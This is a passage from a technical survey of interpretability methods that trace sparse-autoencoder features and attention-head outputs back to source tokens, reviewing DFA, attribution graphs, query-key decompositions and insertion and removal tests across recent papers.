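Kissane and colleagues place the outputs of all heads end to end and train the SAE on the resulting long vector. The feature's direction $w$ then has a separate piece $w^h$ for each head. Apart from constants, the input to the feature's ReLU is

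$$\sum_h w^h \cdot z_i^h = \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^h\,(w^h \cdot v_j^h)$$

Each term on the right belongs to one head and one source position. Summing the terms over heads gives a score for each position, and summing them over positions gives a score for each head. As in DecompX, the split is exact if we hold the attention weights and the layer normalisation scale fixed.

Suppose a single head at the full stop of our film review attends to three words, with these made-up numbers:

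| Source token | Attention weight | Projection on the feature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| "not" | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

"The" gets the most attention, perhaps because it serves as an attention sink, but it contributes the least to the feature's value. "Not" gets a sixth as much attention as "The" but contributes about 13 times as much.

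The contributions add up to 0.73. To get the feature's value, we add the constant $b$ and apply the ReLU. If $b$ is –0.5, the value is 0.23. Removing the contribution of either "not" or "good" would reduce it to 0, even though DFA ranks "not" above "good".

A probe usually reads the hidden state rather than the output of one attention layer. Since each layer only adds to the hidden state, the same calculation gives a term for every source position in every head of every earlier layer. The remaining terms come from the token's own embedding and from the MLPs.

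DFA does not need a general label for each head, which helps because many heads have several functions. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten SAE features most closely associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. The ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, so about 90% of the heads seem to perform at least two tasks. One head in layer 10 helps copy digits and complete web addresses. Switching it off damaged each task more than switching off any other head in that layer did.

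### Repeating the split through earlier layers

Like an attention weight, a DFA score belongs to a position rather than a word. Recursive DFA, also from Kissane and colleagues, therefore repeats the split:

1. Choose an active feature and split its value by source position.
2. Rewrite the hidden state at an important source position as a sum of SAE features plus an error term, and calculate how much each one contributes.
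3. Split one of these features among the token's embedding, its position vector and the outputs of the earlier attention layers and MLPs.
4. Rewrite an earlier attention layer's output as features, choose one, and start again from this position.

Kissane and colleagues applied the procedure to "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", starting from a layer 10 feature at the last token, "'t". The word "is" contributed 0.52, "friend" 0.31 and "Dave" 0.11. They then traced one of the features at "is" back to an attention feature in layer 2 that fires on words following "Dave". Some information about Dave therefore seems to reach the end of the sentence through "is".

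This path explains only a small part of the feature. The feature followed at "is" contributed 0.06 of the 0.52, less than the error term's 0.13. The largest input to that feature came from an MLP in layer 5, where recursive DFA has to stop.

The same paper has stronger evidence about which words matter in the "Mary and John" sentences that Huang and colleagues also studied. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 Small uses a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues removed the features of the layer 5 attention output at the second "John", one at a time. Removing any of three features noticeably weakened the model's preference for "Mary". All three fire on repeated words, but which ones fire depends on whether the first occurrence came before or after "and".

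To test this, the researchers copied the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name from altered prompts into the original run. When the altered prompts had different names and extra text but the same order relative to "and", 93% of the preference remained. Changing only "and" to "alongside" left 43%, and other replacements for "and" left between 29% and 68%.

The evidence for this finding comes from these interventions, not from recursive DFA. The finding also shows how DFA can mislead. For a related feature in layer 3, DFA gave the highest score to the earlier occurrence of the repeated word, which was nearly always next to "and" or "or". A reader who looked only at that score might name "John" as the source and overlook "and".

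### Continuing through an MLP

An MLP can't be split the same way because it isn't linear. One solution is a local linear approximation, which replaces the MLP with its slope at the actual input. This works like gradient times input, but takes the dot product of the feature's gradient with each part of the MLP's input that comes from a head or an embedding.

Suppose an MLP neuron receives the 0.73 from the head in the table and outputs $\text{ReLU}(0.73 - 0.5) = 0.23$. The slope is 1, so the approximation attributes 0.4 to "not", more than the neuron's entire output. DecompX would use a line through the origin and attribute about 0.13 to "not". Removing the 0.4 from "not" would lower the output by 0.23, to 0.

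A path through two MLPs needs two approximations, and their errors can compound.

Attribution graphs avoid this by replacing the MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the MLPs' output using a small number of active features. The graph's nodes are the features active on one prompt, the token embeddings, and the model's possible next tokens. Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025, and *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes how they work.

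With the attention weights and the normalisation fixed, all the computation between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

$$a_s\, (e_t^\top J\, d_s)$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $d_s$ the vector it adds to the hidden state, and $e_t$ the direction that the target feature reads. The matrix $J$ combines all the linear routes between the two, including those through attention heads.

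We trace a feature to tokens by following its incoming edges back to the embeddings. Suppose a negation feature at "good" contributes 0.4 to the verdict feature at the full stop. If the negation feature's activation is 2, with 1.5 from the embedding of "not" and 0.5 from that of "good", the 0.4 splits into 0.3 for "not" and 0.1 for "good". Other paths may add to these scores or cancel them. The transcoders don't reproduce the MLPs perfectly, so the graph also contains error nodes, and a path that reaches one can't continue to a token.

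### What fixed attention weights leave out

DFA and attribution graphs both show what a head copied from a position, but not why it attended there. In the table, "The" contributes only 0.03. Deleting it would move its weight of 0.6 to the other two words, because attention weights must add up to 1. If nothing else changed, "not" would get 0.25 and "good" 0.75, and the total would rise from 0.73 to 1.75. So a token that contributes almost nothing can still lower a feature's value by taking attention from other tokens.

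A token can also increase a head's attention to a different token. Induction heads, for example, continue repeated sequences. After a text of the form "A B C ... A B", such a head attends to "C" and makes the model more likely to predict it. One induction head in GPT-2 Small does this mainly when at least two tokens repeat. When Kissane and colleagues replaced "A" so that only "B" repeated, the head's average attention to "C" fell from 0.55 to 0.05. DFA would attribute the head's contribution to "C", whose content the head copies, even though replacing "A" nearly eliminates that contribution.

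Kamath and colleagues write that this gap makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but this doesn't explain why the model chose that word over the others. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly connects the letter "B" in the list of options to the answer "B", without explaining why the model chose B over A or C.

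A reviewer might find that most of an alarm's value comes from "exploit", although the head attended to that word because of the words "write a working". The DFA trace could then look the same as one for a harmless bug report, even though the difference between the two prompts caused the alarm.

### Explaining an attention score with pairs of features

To explain where a head attends, Kamath and colleagues split its attention score, the number that the softmax turns into a weight. Leaving out constants and scaling, the score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

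$$s_{ij} = h_i^\top W_{QK}\, h_j$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that training has fixed for the head. The hidden state $h_i$ is on the query side, the position from which the head attends, and $h_j$ is on the key side, the position it attends to. If an SAE rewrites both states as sums of features, with activations $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_n$ and directions $d_m$ and $d_n$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_m \sum_n \alpha_m\, \beta_n\, \big(d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n\big)$$

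Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. The full formula also has bias and error terms, which make it exact.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the score is high partly because "Sally" has features for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers changed these features only where they affect attention, in 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Removing the features made Haiku stop repeating "Sally" and predict common names for aunts instead. This is better evidence than the pairs of features alone because it shows that the model's answer depends on these features.

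In another example, two opposite readings have the same source token. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". A feature for plausible properties is active in the first case, and one for contradictory statements in the second. Both get strong input from the position of "banana", but through different heads, because the colour word on the query side determines which heads attend to "banana". Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature on the query side was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". DFA would trace both readings to "banana" and miss the colour word, the only word that differs between the prompts.

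To combine these explanations with a graph, the researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge. The number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they place an SAE after every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, and its attention part is a sum over that layer's heads. However, they no longer use transcoders, so the parts of the graph that pass through MLPs are local approximations again.

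The method also explains an attention score, not the final attention weight, which depends on the scores at all other positions too. A head may attend to "good" because its score there is high or because the scores everywhere else are low. The researchers can list the features that lower other scores, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones. In the multiple-choice example, the trace ended at "correct answer" features on the option "1945", and error nodes hid most of what had activated those features.

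### Features that several heads carry together

Looking for a single responsible head may be a mistake. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports Anthropic's experiments with multitoken transcoders, which imitate a whole attention layer. An encoder finds features at the source position. A learned combination of the layer's heads then moves each feature to other positions, where a decoder turns it back into a vector. The combination learned for each feature shows which heads carry it.

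The researchers trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they allowed only one head per feature, the transcoders needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. This suggests that heads often carry a feature jointly, like the three heads that Busigin and Pinter found working together on split words. One feature tracks whether a negative sentiment is about to be negated and changes sign at the turning point. Someone inspecting heads one at a time might miss such a feature.

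Some features may also be spread over several layers. An SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary.

Multitoken transcoders take their attention weights from the original model, so they don't explain those weights. Jermyn and colleagues call this the main remaining problem. They tried to reproduce a head's attention pattern with matched pairs of query and key features, but the simple version needed too many active features to be accurate. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of its performance, and adding more features didn't help.

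### Looking at one head across many texts

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for examining an attention head on a wide range of texts and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", earlier in the same poem. The pairs of features that produce the attention score match the vowel sound at the end of the two lines, but the head copies the line break. DFA would identify the line break as the source but would not show that the head attended to it because of the rhyme.

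A harder case is a head that often attends to items that don't fit with the others. The researchers wrote 185 sentences claiming that five cities are all in the same country, although one is elsewhere. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city.

In ordinary text, the pattern was much less obvious. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head attended from this "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit organisation, and copied features for Zambia to its position. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The median weight for the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27.

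The "a" was therefore only an intermediate step. To explain why the later head attended to it, we have to apply DFA to the earlier head and trace the features at "a" back to "chikumbuso". Explaining one attention weight can lead to several further traces.

Explanations from single examples may also fail to generalise. Another head connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. Its features suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986. Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand the head that picks out items that don't fit, and many of its examples don't match the pattern they found.

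### Explaining attention without a sparse autoencoder

The methods that split attention scores into SAE features inherit the SAE's errors. The matrix $W_{QK}$ offers another way to divide a score, through its singular value decomposition. This standard operation writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with a strength $\sigma_k$ and two directions $u_k$ and $v_k$, so that

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (h_i \cdot u_k)\,(v_k \cdot h_j)$$

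If only one or two terms are large, the head probably attends because of a few properties in the two hidden states. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for such low-dimensional signals to explain where heads attend.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines whether the directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ correspond to features. In a small artificial model with known features, the directions lined up with the features that the head had to recognise. The paper also proves that this alignment must occur under certain conditions.

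Nobody knows the true features of real models, so they tested a consequence of this idea instead. They subtracted the average score of all other positions from the score of the attended one, which partly accounts for the competition that Kamath and colleagues' method leaves out. In the Pythia-160M heads that matter for sentences with a repeated name, such as the one about Mary and John, one to four terms were typically enough to account for the difference. When they rotated the directions at random but kept the strengths $\sigma_k$, the scores no longer depended on so few terms.

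That control rules out the explanation that a few very large $\sigma_k$ dominate every score. But the directions on the short list may not be meaningful features, because Franco and colleagues did not examine what they represent in the real models. The heads also came from a single well-studied task. A reviewer would still have to interpret each direction and then trace it to words.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides the space in which attention heads compare queries with keys into a few interpretable parts. It reports parts for categories of meaning and for features that bind items in a text together.

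### Training a model to use fewer connections

We can also train the model to use fewer attention connections, which leaves less to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continue training an existing model and add a gate to each connection between two positions in an attention head. The probability that a gate is open depends on the query and the key, and a closed gate blocks the connection completely. The training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's next-token prediction error below a limit.

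After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections on average and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. The training allowed a slightly higher loss than the original models had, 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. Most heads read nothing at most positions, which a head in an ordinary model can't do.

The benefit for tracing is clearest in the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which the model should complete with "small". In the attribution graph, a group of features for "large" at position 5 has direct edges to the prediction "small" at position 8. In the sparse GPT-2, five heads account for 80% of this influence, each through a single connection from position 5 to position 8. In the original model, more than forty heads share it. On average across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer connections to account for 90% of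 an edge. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours.

With only five connections left, the researchers could examine what determined each one. Features for words in quotation marks had the most influence on the query side, while features for both "opposite" and "large" influenced the key side. The word "opposite" therefore affects whether the heads attend to "large", in addition to anything they copy from it.

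Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with Kamath and colleagues' analysis of a French version of the prompt, although in that analysis the important "opposite" features were on the query side. Suppressing them made Haiku predict synonyms of "small" instead of the French for "large". In both studies the word influences attention, but the two models seem to use it at different positions.

The greater drawback is that the five heads explain only the sparse, retrained model. Draye and colleagues show that it performs about as well as the original, but it may reach the same answers in a different way. Someone who can retrain a model before deploying it could monitor the sparse version. But a reviewer explaining an alarm from an existing model can't assume that the original used the same path as the sparse one.

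### Do the graphs predict what happens when a feature is removed?

Researchers can check an attribution graph by removing features. If the graph shows an earlier feature contributing 0.4 to a later one, removing the earlier feature should lower the later one's input by about 0.4. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested such predictions in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two small open models. Most of the SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero.

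Suppose a TopK SAE keeps two features, and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. Removing an earlier feature lowers the second score by 0.2. The graph predicts that the second feature's activation falls from 3 to 2.8 and the third's stays at 0. But the third feature now ranks above the second, so the SAE keeps it instead, and the second's activation drops to 0 while the third's rises to 2.9.

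In the five public pairs of TopK SAEs that Li tested, removing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In the main pair, the graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error of predicting no change. Li's corrected version, the margin graph, lowered the error to 0.121 by applying the predicted changes to all scores and then selecting the top features again.

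The problem is much smaller for SAEs with an ordinary ReLU, the type Kissane and colleagues used, because their features turn on and off gradually. In the one ReLU pair Li tested, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. The standard graph was also accurate for every pair when Li weakened a feature by 10% instead of removing it.

Predicting the features better did not improve predictions of the model's behaviour. Li wrote the predicted feature values back into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, against 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another, the part of the hidden state that the SAE doesn't capture also changes and cancels much of the jump, but the test left this part out. Many of the jumps therefore seem to come from how the SAE represents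 the hidden state, not a large change in the model.

Graphs can also depend on the training run that produced the SAE. Li trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values and tried to rebuild one run's graph from another run's features. Using all of the other run's features recovered 85% of the graph on average, measured by the squared size of its edges. Using only the features selected in the other run recovered 47%. A feature in one graph may therefore be missing from another because its score was just below the cutoff.

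Errors also build up when a trace converts the hidden state into features at every layer. Li predicted the effect of an intervention two layers later. The error was 0.884 when the prediction went through the middle layer's features and 0.053 when Li calculated the slope through both layers directly. Recursive tracing should therefore keep the SAE's error terms instead of dropping them between layers.

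Li's graphs connect features at the same position, with all other positions held fixed, so they don't test whether a trace finds the right source tokens. A graph between positions would have the same cutoffs, and its fixed attention weights would add another source of error. For the 48 interventions Li tested at one position, recomputing the model's layer took 2.9 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph. Someone checking only a few changes can get the exact result by running the model again.

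## Testing a claimed token by inserting or removing it

Changing a token and running the model again is the most direct way to check whether that token is a source of a feature. If an attribution method identifies "good" as a source of the verdict feature, a researcher can replace the word and measure the feature again.

Researchers usually label SAE features without such tests. They collect the texts in which a feature reaches its highest values, mark the tokens where it fires, and describe what the texts have in common. For the verdict feature, the marked tokens might all be full stops. If the texts are all hostile film reviews, they share negative adjectives, the past tense and the subject of film, and researchers can't tell from these texts alone which of those properties the feature depends on. The collection also leaves out similar texts in which the feature stays at zero.

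### Sufficient and necessary tokens

The insertion test adds the claimed token to unrelated texts. If the feature's value rises, the token is sufficient to activate it, at least in those texts. The removal test ablates the token in its original text to check one claim instead of scoring every token. If the value falls, the token was necessary there.

A token can pass one test and fail the other. For the miniature verdict feature from the first section, "not" passes the removal test in "The film was not good." but fails the insertion test. Inserting it into a bread recipe leaves the value at 0, because "not" counts only together with "good". Inserting "terrible" into the recipe raises the value from 0 to 1. In "The film was terrible, just awful.", "terrible" and "awful" both pass the insertion test but fail the removal test, because either may be enough on its own.

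Both tests can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. If "exploit" is inserted into a bread recipe, the feature may react to the interruption as well as to the word. Replacing a word instead of removing it avoids a gap in the sentence, but the new word has its own effects. For example, replacing "good" with "bad" in "not good" gives "not bad", which is mild praise. The result can therefore depend heavily on the replacement, as it did when Kissane and colleagues replaced "and" in their prompts.

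One useful precaution is to insert or replace other tokens in the same way and check whether the feature's activation changes as much. Another is to rewrite the passage fluently, but this changes many words at once, so it is harder to tell which of them mattered.

### Injecting tokens into web text

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied the insertion test to features that researchers might label as "reasoning". To find these features, they compared 1,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning with 1,000 passages of general web text, all cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They did this for each of 14 main configurations, which were combinations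 of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

For each feature, the researchers then listed the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning text. They inserted three of the top ten into web passages, either at the start, spread through the text, or in place of random words. Other variants inserted short sequences of tokens or kept the words that usually precede them. They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$ again, this time between 500 edited and 500 unedited passages:

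$$d = \frac{\text{mean with tokens} - \text{mean without tokens}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The variant with the largest effect determined the feature's class.

| Class | Effect of the inserted tokens | Share of the top 100 features, by configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of at least 0.8 | 23% to 66% |
| Partially token-driven | $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8 | 6% to 16% |
| Weakly token-driven | $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5 | 14% to 25% |
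| Context-dependent | $d$ below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 10% to 55% |

Ma and colleagues emphasise that the first three classes together make up 45% to 90% of the features, but these classes include some quite small effects. If the activations were normally distributed, an edited passage would have a higher activation than an unedited one 71% of the time at a $d$ of 0.8, but only 56% of the time at 0.2. Choosing the best of eight variants also makes large effects more likely, although with 500 passages on each side, chance alone would rarely produce a $d$ of 0.2.

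The results varied between models. In two older models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, fewer than a tenth of the features were in the strongest class, and the average effect was below 0.3.

Ma and colleagues also compared activation sizes in one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. Inserting the tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text. But a few very active features can dominate a mean. The median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 for reasoning text, so for a typical feature the tokens account for only part of the response.

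In the same configuration, putting the tokens at the start of the passage was the most effective variant for 69.7% of the features. Ma and colleagues conclude that a token's presence is usually enough, even without its normal context. But the first positions in a text often serve as attention sinks, which may explain some of the effect. Inserting unrelated tokens there would have been a useful control, because a comparison with unedited passages can't separate the effect of these particular tokens from the effect of inserting any tokens at all.

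### Token concentration

Ma and colleagues also calculated how much of a feature's activation occurs at a few tokens. They took the 30 tokens with the highest average activation and divided the activation at those tokens by the total:

$$\text{concentration} = \frac{\text{activation at the top 30 tokens}}{\text{activation at all tokens}}$$

If a feature's activations add up to 200 over all the reasoning text, and 120 of that total comes from "wait", "but" and 28 other tokens, its concentration is 0.6. Between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features had a concentration above 0.5, depending on the configuration.

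A high concentration score is a reason to suspect that a feature detects particular words, but it only measures where the feature fires. For example, a verdict feature that fired only on full stops would have a concentration of 1, but adding full stops to a bread recipe would not activate the feature, because it responds to information from earlier words.

Concentration can't replace the insertion test, because the two measures often disagree. In layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, only 32% of the features selected on mathematics problems had a concentration above 0.5, but 90% reacted to inserted tokens. The other reasoning dataset, which covers general questions, gave more features above 0.5 than the mathematics problems did in all seven combinations of model and layer, but fewer that reacted to inserted tokens in five of the seven.

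### Features with abstract labels

Features in the context-dependent class might still represent reasoning. To test this, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the passages and tokens that most activated a feature and asked it to guess what the feature detects. The model then wrote texts that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the original reasoning. The researchers counted a text without reasoning as evidence against the "reasoning" label if it raised the feature's activation above half of its original maximum, and a paraphrase if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

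None of the 248 features tested this way in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. For example, one feature fired on explanations of the form "To do this, I first need to... Then I must...". It also fired on directions to a ruined temple that used the same construction, but barely fired on explanations written in another style.

This is good evidence that the label "reasoning" is too broad for these features, but the test is hard for a feature to pass. Gemini could try up to 50 texts of each kind, and the search stopped once it had three successes of each. It would help to know how many features with an undisputed meaning would pass the same test. Some paraphrases also removed more than the style. In one example, a passage in which the writer works out that a problem calls for subtraction became a short explanation that it requires "basic arithmetic". A feature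 for working something out step by step could reasonably not activate on that paraphrase.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the way SAEs are trained favours such features. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue of strength 1, such as the word "wait". Everything else about the reasoning also has a total squared strength of 1, but it is spread over 100 directions, with a strength of about 0.1 in each. A common training penalty for using many features shrinks every strength towards zero by a fixed amount, say 0.2. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while nearly all the smaller strengths become zero, leaving only about 1% of their total squared strength. This simplified model explains why an SAE might find the cue more easily than the reasoning, but doesn't prove that this happens in practice.

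An abstract label such as "harmful request" is therefore a hypothesis. The feature may respond mainly to words that are common in harmful requests, as *False Sense of Security* found for probes. Ma and colleagues note that a feature could respond to both a cue and the reasoning itself, or that reasoning could be spread over many features. Their results concern the labels of single features and don't show that the models lack an internal representation of reasoning.

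### New texts that resemble the examples

A feature can also fail to fire on texts that seem to match its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. They avoided written descriptions because, when a feature doesn't fire on a text that fits its description, either the feature or the description could be at fault.

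Instead, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts that activated a feature and asked for ten new texts like them. If the feature fired on seven of the ten, its sensitivity was 0.7. In one example, the excerpts mention the price of watermelons or a watermelon-eating contest, and a new text might list watermelon as a sorbet ingredient.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well, but some that seemed easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 features with high scores on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) fired on at most a fifth. Tian and colleagues' phrase "many interpretable features" therefore somewhat overstates how many did poorly.

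The failures don't seem to come from badly written texts. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts.

Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity on average, with values of 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. One possible cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on a text about algebra because the SAE has a separate algebra feature. The absence of activation in a "harmful request" feature is therefore weak evidence that a request is harmless.

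Sensitivity alone doesn't identify source tokens. The new texts resemble the examples in both wording and subject, so a feature that fires on all ten may respond to "watermelon", to fruit, or to food in general. Separating these possibilities would require texts that share one property with the examples but not the others.

The test also excludes many features whose sources may be hardest to find. Each excerpt contained the token where the feature fired and ten tokens on either side. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and kept the others only if at least 90% of their excerpts still activated them. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed both filters. Those that failed the excerpt filter probably depend on words further away, as a feature representing a reviewer's verdict might at the end of a long review.

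### Deleting the feature instead of the token

The tests so far change the text and measure the feature. We can also leave the text alone, change the feature and measure the model's output. Either effect can exist without the other. A word may activate a probe that has no influence on the model's reply, as Palit and colleagues found with toxic quotations.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested the effect on the output for the simplest kind of feature, one that mainly represents a single word and its variants. To select these features, they compared the direction that each feature adds to the hidden state with the embedding of every token, and kept the features whose best token had a much higher similarity than the second best.

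Wherever such a feature was active, with activation $f$ and direction $d$, they subtracted its contribution from the hidden state:

$$h' = h - f\,d$$

They then measured how much the model's logit for the matching token changed. The softmax turns this logit into the probability that the token comes next. For comparison, they also removed other features with similar activations. The texts were 4,096 passages of 128 tokens each.

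Removing the single-token features lowered the matching token's logit significantly more than removing the other features in 178 of 208 layers tested across seven combinations of model and SAE. The way the features were selected explains part of this result. Gemma-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so subtracting a direction that resembles a token's embedding tends to lower that token's logit. But when Cho and colleagues compared the single-token features with others that resembled token embeddings equally well, the difference was still significant in eight of nine cases.

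The effects were often small. Content nouns made up about half of the features, and their logits fell by 0.063 on average. If all other logits stayed the same, this would lower the odds of the token by about 6%. Only 13% of these features changed the logit by more than 0.1 in either direction. For numbers, the average drop was 0.522, which would lower the odds by about 41% under the same assumption. "Causally necessary" is therefore a strong term for a contribution that often has little effect on the logit.

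The effect also depended on the layer and the SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, the average drop with one family of SAEs was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. Cho and colleagues also checked whether the token's rank in the same layer stayed within twice its original value after a deletion. It did for 96% to 98% of the features in two Llama-type models, but only for 62% to 71% in the Gemma-2 models. They attribute the difference to the SAEs, but both the models and the SAE families differed, so the model could also be responsible. The comparison in Gemma-3-1B is more convincing because it used two SAE families on the same model, which gave 91% and 68%.

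None of these numbers measures a token's effect on a feature. The word stays in the text throughout, so the experiment doesn't test whether the feature would have fired without it. Conversely, if replacing "exploit" in a prompt changes the reply, then the word affects the reply, but the effect may not go through the feature that set off the alarm. To establish the whole path, a researcher needs to show that the word changes the feature and that the feature changes the reply.

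Strengthening a feature is no better a test of its label. When Ma and colleagues amplified three supposed reasoning features in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Strongly amplifying many other directions might lower accuracy by a similar amount. If a feature only detects "wait", amplifying it may make the model write "wait" more often and reconsider its answer, which could look like an effect on reasoning.

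### Features that steer attention

Some features may have no matching word. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study features from the weights of the SAE and the model, without collecting texts. They treat a feature as two directions, one it reads from the hidden state and one it adds when it fires. Comparing the first with the token embeddings gives a list of input tokens that might activate the feature. Comparing the second with the vectors the model uses for prediction gives a list of tokens the feature makes more likely.

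Both lists have a first entry even if the match is poor, so Liu and Deng count a feature as matching a word only if the top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passed had variants of "freezer", "cold" and "ice" at the top.

By this standard, about 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B matched output tokens, averaged over the layers. The share ranged from about 10% with the strictest cutoffs to 50% with the loosest. The pattern across layers varied less with the cutoffs. In Gemma-2, matching features were most common in early and late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, features in the early layers matched input tokens and those in the later layers matched output tokens.

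Liu and Deng then calculated how much each pair of features can add to a head's attention score in the next layer. Kamath and colleagues split the score into pairs in the same way, but they also use the activations from a particular text. At every depth, Liu and Deng found some features that direct attention almost entirely towards a few others and some that attract attention from many. They write that a feature can have a precise role in directing attention without matching a recognisable token on either the input or the output side.

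To test this, they removed the features from texts that strongly activated them and measured the change in attention. For features that direct attention, the typical change was 43 to 2,161 times as large as for other features of similar strength in the same place, depending on the layer and model. For features that attract attention, it was 9 to 37 times as large. So features identified from the weights do affect attention, though the test covers only the next layer and texts that strongly activate the features.

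A feature may also play both roles, representing a word and influencing attention. In Gemma-2, features that match words generally had less influence on attention than other features, but in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, features that match input tokens could have more.

### When no single word is the answer

A feature that matches no token can still have source tokens in a particular text. The comparison uses the original embeddings, but the layers below the feature have already combined and changed the words' representations. A verdict feature may read a direction that doesn't resemble the embedding of "not" or "good", even though removing either word would switch the feature off. Liu and Deng's removal experiments don't test what activates a feature either, because they change only what it adds.

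A method that must return a word will return one even when none fits. Sorting the vocabulary by similarity, for example, always puts some token first. Hou and Castanon's method keeps only words from the input, so the result looks relevant to the prompt even if the match is poor. Short labels for features that steer attention have the same problem. "Cold" may be a fair description of the freezer feature, but a feature that makes a head attend to the object of a request might have only an arbitrary list of nearest tokens.

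Such methods should therefore be able to return no token when none matches well enough. On a given prompt, the removal test can show whether a word, a phrase or a whole construction activates the feature. In the temple example, no single word explains the activation, but changing the "To..., first..., then..." construction might lower it sharply. If replacing each word separately makes little difference, the reviewer can test longer spans, starting with any suggested by attribution scores or attention traces. ContextCite's random removals could help narrow the search in a long prompt, although its linear formula would miss some combinations.
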